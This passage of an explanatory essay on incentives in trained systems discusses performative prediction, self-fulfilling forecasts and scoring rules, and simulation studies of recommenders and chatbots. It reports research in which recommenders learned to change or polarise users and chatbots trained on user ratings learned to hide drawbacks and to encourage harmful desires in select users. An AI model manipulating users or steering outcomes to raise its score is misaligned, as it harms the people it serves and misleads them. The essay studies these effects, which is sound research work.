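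Kenton and colleagues found this ambiguity in a published diagram of such a recommender. Its designers had concluded from the diagram that the system had no incentive to control how opinions changed. But if the click predictions come from past data, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predictions, which in turn change the policy. The recommender would still be adapting to its own influence on people. The diagram fits both the safe and unsafe versions because it leaves out the mechanism variables.

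### Choosing what to measure

The verdicts also depend on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, their procedure identifies the blueprint as a decision aimed at correct readings. If the researcher leaves out the blueprint, the procedure identifies the thermometer as the decision instead. They think this is reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that thermometer. But the procedure could also identify a recommender's rankings as a decision simply because the researcher left out the retraining that produced them. Abel and colleagues cite this dependence to support their view that agency is relative to a frame.

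Leaving an agent out of a diagram of a system can also be falsely reassuring. In a common form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic is trained only to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram with the critic as its only agent can make it look as if the system isn't trying to affect the reward, although the actor and critic together are.

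The news recommender similarly combines a model that predicts clicks with software that sorts stories by those predictions. When the model predicts today's clicks, the whole system pursues today's clicks. If the company instead had the model predict each reader's clicks over the next 100 days, an accurate model would predict more clicks for the early angry stories, and the software would put them first. The system would then be changing readers to get clicks, even though the model would still be a predictor trained only for accuracy.

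*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* warns that removing an incentive to control one variable has little practical value if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose engineers stop rewarding a system for changing users' tastes but still reward it for users' loyalty. If users who like angry stories visit more often, training still indirectly rewards the system for giving users that taste.

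In a critique in the comments on *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov argues that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can alter it and it can be observed only through its object-level variable. How a person's tastes respond to news is arguably such a mechanism. Researchers can change it in a simulated reader, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

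The general procedure for discovering agents would also be very expensive. It measures each variable while setting all the others to every possible combination of values. With ten yes-or-no variables, that could take

10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 experiments,

and many of them might involve retraining. Faster procedures exist, but they need extra assumptions. The recommender test looks at only one link, so it could take as few as two training runs, plus repeats to allow for chance. With live readers, however, each run would last at least 100 days, and some people would be getting angry stories they didn't yet like.

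Carroll and colleagues offer a less demanding substitute. They fit a model of users to past interactions and use it to estimate how an undeployed recommender would shift users' preferences. Their estimates were accurate in simulations, but the method is likely to be least reliable for recommendations unlike any in the past data. When asked about the practical demands of such experiments, one of the *Discovering Agents* researchers said the experiments are mainly of conceptual value, because knowing what one could do in principle makes vague arguments about agents more precise.

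### Adapting without retraining

The verdict on frozen policies fits a thermostat better than a language model. A language model with fixed parameters can read that the cheese has moved, work out what follows and go left. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents series of related tasks in settings such as a code repository or a database. When the agents kept their past experience in the text they could read, their average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4% with no change to their parameters. Updating the parameters as well raised it only to 51.6%. This shows that the agents could learn about their surroundings without retraining, but it doesn't show which goals they had.

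Whether such a model counts as an agent depends on what we call its policy. If the policy is the complete rule that turns any text into a response, it never changes, but if it is how the model behaves after reading about the cheese, it can change in seconds. Leventov makes a related objection that people can switch policies after a single event, so it is hard to distinguish a lasting mechanism in them from what happens on one trial.

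One solution is to treat adaptation as a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use a scale from Dennett that ranks systems by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They put language models at the top of the scale because people can teach them things in a prompt. They also suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to each kind of change. A recommender that adapts only through nightly retraining would score low on speed.

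*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports small tests of this kind on the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which moved through a grid towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, which rules out a simple habit such as always going right. In another version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs.

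That is roughly what we would expect if the model treated the key as a means to the goal. The remaining 17% is harder to explain. Only about 3% of the model's moves were worse than the best available, but three quarters of those went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Some of the moves may also have been towards the key by chance.

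Researchers can change a system's internal states as well as the world around it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes using interventions to test whether a system only appears to have a goal or has mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one. For example, we could turn a thermostat's dial and see whether it then keeps the room at the new temperature.

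Language models have no such dial. In the grid experiments, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once.

Luo and Pan (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, could read from a model's internal states which available action was better, even when the model preferred a worse one. Pushing those states in the direction that encoded higher value had small and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. They then learned a more complicated edit from the natural differences between states when one action is worth more than another, and this changed the model's preferences more reliably. So if a simple edit doesn't change what a model does, this is only weak evidence that the information plays no part in its choices.

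## Predictions that change what they predict

A recommender that shows angry stories first changes its readers over weeks, and engineers need a careful experiment to find out whether training responded to that change. A public forecast can affect people much faster, because they read it and react before the outcome is known. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly which forecasts would be favoured by training for accuracy.

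### A run on a sound bank

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a fictional bank. The bank is sound, but a rumour convinces some depositors that it isn't, and they withdraw their money. Others see the queue and join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so this one fails, and the rumour comes true.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes a process in which people believe something, act on the belief, and so make it true. At least some of them must also misunderstand the causes. In a bank run, the depositors think they spotted a weak bank and don't realise that they weakened it. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs doesn't count their belief as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Other beliefs make themselves false, and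 Merton called these suicidal prophecies.

A self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to recognise from outside, because a bank that people expected to fail may have been insolvent anyway. The best test is to change the belief and see whether the outcome changes too. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people chose five times between taking one box and taking two, and learned after each choice what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because more of them chose two boxes. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. An AI that makes the same prediction every time isn't learning or pursuing accuracy, but an observer who saw only its results might think it was getting better.

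### Stable forecasts and low-error forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into machine learning. It defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Researchers who study performative prediction distinguish two properties that engineers might want in a model. A model is **performatively stable** if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that result from its own deployment, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A model is **performatively optimal** if deploying it leads to a lower loss than deploying any other model would, counting each model's effect on the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, relates the framework to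 Stackelberg games in economics, in which one player moves first and the others respond.

Suppose a newspaper's software publishes a probability *p* that a small bank will suffer a run this month, and that there are many similar banks. Depositors read the forecast, so the real probability of a run is

q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The software starts by publishing a forecast of 0.9 for every bank, and 74% of them have runs. Engineers retrain it on those results, so it publishes 0.74 the next month, and 64.4% have runs. The next forecasts are 0.644 and 0.586, and they keep falling until they settle at 0.5, because a forecast of 0.5 produces runs at exactly half the banks.

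To compare forecasts, we can split the expected squared error into two parts:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster can reduce the second part only by changing the event.

| Forecast | Real probability of a run | Error from being wrong | Error from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
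| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.74 | 0.644 | 0.009 | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.026 | 0.192 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Each round of retraining fits the model to the latest results but increases its total error on the next results. The stable forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but no other forecast has a higher expected error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that this can happen even when the loss function is well behaved.

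Retraining only makes the forecast drift towards 0.5 and never compares what would happen under different forecasts. A forecaster that chose *p* for its effect would pick 0 or 1 and get an expected error of 0.20, although its forecast would then differ from the true probability by 0.2. That forecaster is steering, since it makes a less accurate forecast in order to make the event easier to predict. Runs at 20% of the banks and runs at 80% of them earn the same score, so it has no incentive to steer one way rather than the other.

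A forecaster can steer even if it is myopic, meaning that it optimises only the present step's score and ignores effects on later steps. Myopia would stop a recommender from giving up clicks today to get more in March. It doesn't stop the forecaster from steering here, because the run happens before the newspaper scores the forecast.

The example assumes that depositors respond very strongly. If the forecast could move the probability of a run only between 0.4 and 0.6, the honest forecast of 0.5 would also have the lowest error, so steering would not reduce the error. If it could move the probability between 0.5 and 0.7, retraining would settle at 0.625 and the lowest-error forecast would be 0.667, but moving to that forecast would reduce the expected error by only about 0.001.

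### Which training drifts and which steers

Suppose the software is publishing a forecast of 0.9, and engineers train it in small steps instead of refitting it every month. After each outcome, they move the forecast slightly towards what happened. Since 74% of banks have runs, they lower it on average, towards 0.74.

This nudge treats the outcome as given. The slope of the expected error, with the probability of a run held fixed, is

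2 × (0.9 − 0.74) = 0.32.

It is positive, so lowering the forecast lowers the error. But the forecast also affects the probability of a run, which adds

0.6 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −0.48.

The full slope is therefore −0.16, and an engineer who included the effect would raise the forecast towards 1. The two kinds of training move the forecast in opposite directions from the same starting point.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, explain which common methods leave the effect out. Gradient steps on observed outcomes do. Reinforcement-learning methods that try various forecasts and learn which ones scored well do not, because a forecast's score already reflects what it did to the world. Nor does an outer search that compares whole learning algorithms by the scores they accumulate. In the bank example, the methods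 give these results:

| Training arrangement | Where the forecast ends up |
|---|---|
| Fit the model once to a fixed record and freeze it | The rate of runs in that record |
| Refit it to each month's results | 0.5 |
| Take a small gradient step after each outcome | 0.5 |
| Try varied forecasts and reinforce those that score well | 0 or 1 |
| Run several versions and keep the most accurate | The version furthest from 0.5 |

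In the last arrangement, engineers run ten versions of a news model and keep the best. Krueger and colleagues tested a similar kind of selection in simulations. Selecting this way takes a lot of data. A version that forecasts 0.9 scores 0.032 better on average than one that forecasts 0.5, but its score varies so much from bank to bank that the engineers would need around 480 outcomes for the difference to reach two standard errors. With a few dozen banks, they would be choosing largely by luck.

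*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists further ways steering could arise without anyone training for it directly. A model might run its own search and choose among forecasts by their expected score. Or a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly when deployed where it can detect its own influence on the outcome. The table can't rule out either possibility, because both depend on what the trained model does internally.

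### The Predict-O-Matic

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, a company builds a forecasting machine and trains it only to be accurate. One of its engineers worries that if the machine forecasts rising share prices, people will buy shares and prices will rise. The machine might then come to favour such forecasts because they turn out right. The engineer reasons that if the machine takes its own answer into account, the probability of the event given that answer has to be one.

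John Maxwell doubted this in a reply on the forum LessWrong, and offered $100 to the first person who could explain clearly how such a machine would go wrong. Maxwell argued that a learning algorithm looks for patterns in facts about the machine just as it would in any other training data. Maxwell also argued that the machine can't check what publishing a forecast would do while it is still working out that forecast, because the forecast isn't yet among its inputs.

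A stock analyst can make such a check. An analyst about to publish a column calling a share overvalued might realise that readers will sell and that the share will soon stop being overvalued. The analyst could then look for something to write that would still be true after readers had reacted. Maxwell considers this search an extra step that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

One commenter objected that Maxwell had in mind a machine trained on a fixed record. If the company instead had the machine forecast live events and trained it on the outcomes, the commenter argued, models that found self-fulfilling forecasts would be right more often, and training would keep those models. Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, not the design under discussion.

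The bank example supports parts of both arguments. Maxwell is right about the fixed record, and right that gradient steps on live outcomes never favour a forecast because of its effect. But those steps still end at 0.5, which is a self-fulfilling forecast. The commenter is right that trial and error on live events rewards forecasts for their effects, but in this example it rewards 0 or 1, and neither comes fully true. The engineer's claim about certainty doesn't hold for published probabilities, since anyone who knows that the machine will publish 0.9 should expect a run with probability 0.74.

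Both sides looked for self-fulfilling forecasts as the sign of trouble. In this case, however, a forecaster arrives at an exactly self-fulfilling forecast by drifting, and its forecasts are inaccurate when it steers.

Maxwell later granted some of this. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how a machine could reach self-fulfilling forecasts with no special awareness of itself. People might keep asking it the same question while it learns of its last answer, which again produces the sequence 0.9, 0.74, 0.644. A machine might also simulate a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a still weaker copy, and so on until the innermost one fails. If the innermost copy outputs 0.9, the copy above it outputs 0.74 and the next outputs 0.644, so the machine's forecast drifts towards 0.5 before it has published anything.

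Maxwell's other route starts with a machine believing that some predictor is always right. The machine might then keep revising its picture of the future until the predictor's forecast and the outcome agree. The predictor could be a different machine, so keeping a machine unaware of its own existence wouldn't solve the problem. Maxwell suggests asking for forecasts on the assumption that everyone will ignore them. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' safety proposal takes a related approach by trying to keep any effects of a forecast out of the training.

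### Scoring rules when forecasts have effects

A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast based on the outcome. Under a strictly proper rule, such as squared error or log loss, forecasters who can't influence the outcome get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that these rules can reward manipulation when forecasts influence yes-or-no events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in the model studied.

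Switching to log loss would not fix the newspaper's software. A forecast of 1 would now incur an infinite loss whenever a bank survived, but the lowest expected log loss comes at a forecast of about 0.835 (or 0.165). A forecast of 0.835 leads to runs with probability 0.70, so the steering forecaster is still wrong by 0.13, compared with 0.2 before.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the honest one, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. For events with two outcomes, they can design a scoring rule whose best forecast is arbitrarily close to honest, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the world responds to the forecast. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. An expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, they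 prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest.

There may also be more than one honest forecast. In their example of a bank run, depositors respond so that three forecasts are exactly self-fulfilling: 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining from anywhere below 60% leads to 10%, and from anywhere above it to 90%, so the chance of a run depends on the software's starting forecast. A forecaster that minimised squared error would instead put the chance of a run at 100%. A run would then happen 94.6% of the time, giving an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%.

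Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces. In the newspaper example, this removes the column for unpredictability. The forecast of 0.5 then scores a perfect 0 and the forecast of 1 scores 0.04, so there is nothing to gain by steering. The newspaper doesn't know the true probability, but it can estimate the gap from several outcomes under the same forecast. If it forecasts 1 for ten banks and eight have runs, the estimate is

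(0.8 − 1)² − (0.8 × 0.2)/9 ≈ 0.022,

where the subtracted term corrects for chance. Such estimates average out to the true 0.04. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes, which makes it hard to apply to something like a single presidential election.

Some events cannot be forecast honestly. Boeken and colleagues imagine that officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above one half, and that this always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above or below one half is then wrong. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting what will happen if officials act and what will happen if they don't, since publishing the forecast doesn't change either answer.

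But conditional forecasts give a forecaster a new way to steer the outcome. Suppose a patient will take whichever of two treatments has the better forecast, and that the real chances of success are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster sends the patient to the first treatment and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first treatment a 20% chance sends the patient to the second and has an expected error of only 0.19, because the second treatment's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody catches the lie, because the patient never tries the first treatment.

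Hudson removes this incentive by using at least two forecasters and rewarding each one with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. An event that is easier to predict raises every forecaster's score equally, so the gains cancel. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only a zero-sum rule like this one can make honesty the best strategy while the user always takes the best option. The proof assumes that the forecasters all know the true probabilities. In a small simulation with eight possible actions, ordinary training produced forecasters that were accurate about the action taken and increasingly inaccurate about the rest, and the user's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training avoided both problems. But Hudson deliberately let the training take account of each forecast's effect on the user's choice, so we can't infer from the simulation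 how often ordinary training would produce steering.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) suggests a simpler remedy, which is to score the forecast, where possible, against something it can't change, such as a decision someone made before reading it.

These results show what could happen under stated assumptions about how people respond to forecasts and how the system is trained, but not how often it does happen. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 worlds with five possible outcomes and found that the best-scoring forecast was, on average, a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. However, they drew each world's response to forecasts at random, and real depositors, voters and patients might respond much less strongly.

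### Organisms that only predict

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a theory, known as active inference, in which living things do nothing but minimise a kind of prediction error. The quantity at stake is surprise, which is the log loss of an organism's internal model on what it senses. (Organisms can't calculate it exactly, so in the theory they minimise an upper limit on it called free energy.)

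An organism can reduce surprise by changing its predictions or by changing what it senses. When a person whose brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C starts to feel cold, they put on a coat instead of revising the prediction. In this theory, a desire is a prediction that the organism keeps and makes true by acting.

Critics objected that a creature wanting only to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston replied in 2012, in a dialogue with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, that surprise depends on what the creature expects. People expect to eat, move about and see daylight. After a day in the dark room they would be hungry. If their model gave that state a probability of one in a thousand, their surprise would be ln 1000, or about 6.9, which is about ten times the surprise of losing a coin toss.

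This answers the objection, but only by putting the goals into the expectations. A creature that firmly expects to be fed, and acts whenever it isn't, has what most people would call a desire for food. A theorist who is free to choose the expectations could describe almost any behaviour as minimising surprise, much as McGregor and colleagues could find a goal for every deterministic system. Active inference is therefore a way of writing goals as predictions, and it gives little reason to think that a system trained to predict will acquire goals.

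The newspaper's software also responds to a failed prediction very differently from Friston's organism. When it publishes 0.9 and only 74% of the banks have runs, retraining moves the forecast to 0.74. To behave like the organism, it would have to keep its forecast at 0.9 and frighten more depositors until 90% of the banks had runs.

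## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

In the bank example, the newspaper's forecast drifted to 0.5 under some kinds of training and moved to 0 or 1 under others, though the engineers always scored it on accuracy. Krueger and colleagues found a similar split in experiments with small simulated worlds, where a learner could improve its later scores by changing its own future data. Only some training methods produced learners that did so.

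Such changes aren't always a fault. A good collision warning makes drivers brake, so many of the crashes it predicts never happen. This is also auto-induced distributional shift, but it serves the purpose people built the system for, which isn't true when a news recommender makes its readers easier to predict.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive **present** if some behaviour would raise a learner's score. It is **revealed** to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would behave that way more often than chance would explain. Otherwise it is **hidden**. A learner has **pursued** the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

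In the news example, there is an incentive to drive away the wide readers, but it is hidden from a model that learns from one click at a time. Keeping the most accurate of ten versions after six months can reveal the incentive. Even then, the selected model might not drive those readers away, because learning which stories do so could be too hard, or improving its predictions could be an easier way to raise its score.

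This makes a negative result hard to interpret. If a recommender does not change its readers, the incentive may be hidden, or the recommender may have failed to learn how to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tests so simple that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour.

### A bad prediction that pays off later

In the supervised-learning test, a learner predicts two numbers, A and B, at every step. Both come from bell curves centred on 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A is exactly 0 at the next step.

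Suppose that both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an expected squared error at each step of

1 + 1 = 2.

A learner that always predicts 0 for A and just over 0.5 for B has an expected error of about

0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25.

The second learner does better overall, but each of its predictions for B is worse than it could be. Lowering that prediction to 0 at any single step would reduce the error at that step by 0.25 and increase the error only at the next step. Training by small gradient steps on the present error should therefore push the prediction back to 0.

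The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the present reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating counts as a failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve its own situation later. A recommender that led with unpopular angry stories for two weeks would be doing the same.

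Learners with ordinary training passed both tests, and almost never exploited the hidden incentive.

### What an outer loop can select

Krueger and colleagues then added **population-based training**, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, an outer loop compares their latest scores and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Between comparisons, each learner still trains only on its present score.

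Learners in large populations now often failed both tests. Failures were more common with more learners and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that makes the lower-scoring prediction, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Surprisingly, some learners failed even when the outer loop compared them after every step, which left no apparent time for a sacrifice to be rewarded. The loop compares only one round's rewards, but those rewards depend on what each learner did before, and a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too. Suppose five learners are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It gets 1/2 while the others get 0, so the outer loop copies it. In the next round, it faces its own earlier defection and gets −1/2. The same happens to the copy a round later, and the outer loop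 gradually replaces both with cooperators.

To check that this correlation could be enough, Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning without an outer loop. The learner estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If it had cooperated and defected equally often in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that tends to repeat its last action mostly gets 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting. This raises the estimate for cooperating and lowers the one for defecting, so the two can end up about equal. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it was supposed to maximize only the present reward.

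That result occurred in only 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, all of which had an artificial start. The researchers gave the learner one invented memory of defecting and getting −1/2, and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner set to ignore the future won't necessarily behave as if it does, but gives little idea of how often it fails to.

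In both tests, Krueger and colleagues used the same loss or rewards with and without the outer loop. The outer loop changed only what the training process could select for. The learner in the supervised test was just two adjustable numbers, and in the population-based version of the prisoner's dilemma it was a single number that set its chance of defecting. Both were too simple to have an internal state that represented a future outcome. If we ascribe an aim to anything here, the training process is a much better candidate than the trained model.

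### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten kinds of reader and ten kinds of article. At each step, the simulation draws a reader, and it draws loyal kinds more often. The recommender, a small neural network trained to predict clicks, chooses an article for the top of the page. The reader then clicks on an article according to their interests.

Two rules change the readers. Each kind of reader becomes more loyal in proportion to its interest in the top article, so kinds that the site serves badly gradually make up less of the audience. Readers also become more interested in the top article's topic and less interested in other topics. Krueger and colleagues based the second rule on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

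Twenty learners each had their own copy of the site, and every copy started with the same readers. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps, and 20 without it. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one kind of reader typically dominated the site.

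Accurate recommendations change readers anyway in this simulation, so this result alone doesn't show that the outer loop selected recommenders for changing them. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared equally accurate learners. Above about 60% accuracy, learners with the outer loop had changed their readers more than learners without it. Below 60%, they had changed them less, perhaps because they had reached the same accuracy sooner. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive.

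The pattern held across various simulation settings, as long as all kinds of reader were about equally common at first and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests did. The simulation does not establish whether real audiences meet these conditions.

### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called **context swapping**, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment. If a learner takes a loss in one copy that leads to a later benefit, another learner receives that benefit. The outer loop is then less likely to favour the learner that took the loss.

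In the two simple tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training. It also kept the Q-learner from cooperating most of the time in any run. The main exception was small populations that the outer loop compared after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work well on the simulated news site. The copies of the site start out the same but diverge, so a learner keeps moving between audiences with different tastes. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping slowed learning when there was no outer loop and, when there was one, had little effect on how much readers changed.

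*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* repeated the recommender experiment with 100 random seeds and got a worse result. Swapping reduced the change in readers' preferences at first but increased it by the end, because the recommenders became more accurate through experience with varied audiences.

### Recommenders built to look ahead

In these experiments, the designers wanted learners to ignore the future. Some companies instead use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period. This training openly rewards the learner for changing users when that increases engagement.

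Carroll and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle. The users' tastes start at around 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly if their tastes move to certain other parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. They also tend to adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues measured engagement, which they define as how well the items users chose suited their current tastes. They also measured how well those items suited the users' initial tastes, and the tastes users would have developed with a random feed. They treat tastes under a random feed as a rough stand-in for how people would change naturally. To penalise a recommender for changing its users, they trained it on all three measures instead of engagement alone.

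| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by leading users to choose items that would hardly have suited their original tastes. The myopic recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction but less far.

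The penalty cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalised recommender was trained on the measures in the other two columns, so its large gains there are less impressive than they look. They don't show that users would approve of the result.

A real company can't observe its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender on a learned model of users, fitted to 7,500 simulated sessions of clicks. The penalised recommender trained on this model scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, close to the 16.05 for the one trained directly on the simulated users. The learned model was less reliable for detecting problems, because it estimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's combined score at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the penalised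 recommender higher, but an engineer relying on it would have underestimated the difference.

### Tampering with users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) precisely defines the behaviour that worries Russell. A recommender exploits **user tampering** if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same learning process would have taught it to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This definition is close to Kenton and colleagues' test for agents.

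Their simulated recommender shows a reader 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trains on five readers, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever a left-wing reader gets a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles goes up on average, to a maximum of 75%. The same happens in reverse to right-wing readers.

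Suppose that each opposing article multiplies that chance by 1.1. Showing the strongly left-wing reader a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one costs

0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 clicks,

but it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 40% to 44%. Eight more left-wing articles then bring in an extra

8 × 0.04 = 0.32 clicks,

so an early right-wing article is worth showing.

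Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learner that weighted future clicks almost as heavily as present ones, and it learned a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing reader, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the reader's politics. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. For right-wing readers, it used the same strategy with left and right swapped. Centrists, who could not be polarised in the simulation, got articles that matched their existing tastes. The same phases appeared with four kinds of reader that were not included in training.

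Kasirzadeh and Evans inferred tampering because the recommender showed right-wing articles to left-wing readers, which a recommender optimized only for the next click would have no reason to do. They didn't retrain it in a simulation where recommendations leave users' views unchanged, as their own definition suggests. The recommender might have shown some of the opposing articles to identify which side the reader was on.

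Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a much cruder recommender did about as well as the Q-learner. It chose the first ten articles at random, then stuck with whichever source had the best record. They thought this made the Q-learner's behaviour more worrying, because it kept converging on tampering even though a safer strategy would have earned similar rewards. However, about three of ten random articles come from the opposing side, so the crude recommender also polarised partisan readers by accident and later benefited from it.

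In his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave recommenders rewards designed to encourage them to polarise or depolarise simulated users. Because the designer intended this effect, the experiment is about deliberate misuse rather than hidden incentives.

### Language models in place of users

More recent simulations replace hand-written formulas for users with language models, which can read and react to text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned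 to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead and so raised its later ratings. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about desires such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging these desires. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues in their backgrounds and encouraged their desires, while still giving the others appropriate advice. This could do great harm, but the chatbot only had to learn who would reward which answer and didn't need to change anyone's preferences.

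In other simulations, feedback loops change a system or its users even though nothing rewards the change. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two identical copies of a language model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democrats and the other from one that was 90% Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Random variation in training may explain some of this, but the average difference went in the expected political direction in every run.

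Törnberg and colleagues then simulated people choosing between such models. The models attracted politically different audiences, learned from them and moved further apart. This resembles the change in the mix of readers on Krueger and colleagues' news site, except that nothing selected a model for dividing its audience. Pooling the feedback reduced the divergence. Two copies of a small model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population, although the researchers ran each condition only once. However, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) raises the concern that a language model that learns from all its users collectively, and also influences them, could cause the whole group's opinions to stagnate.

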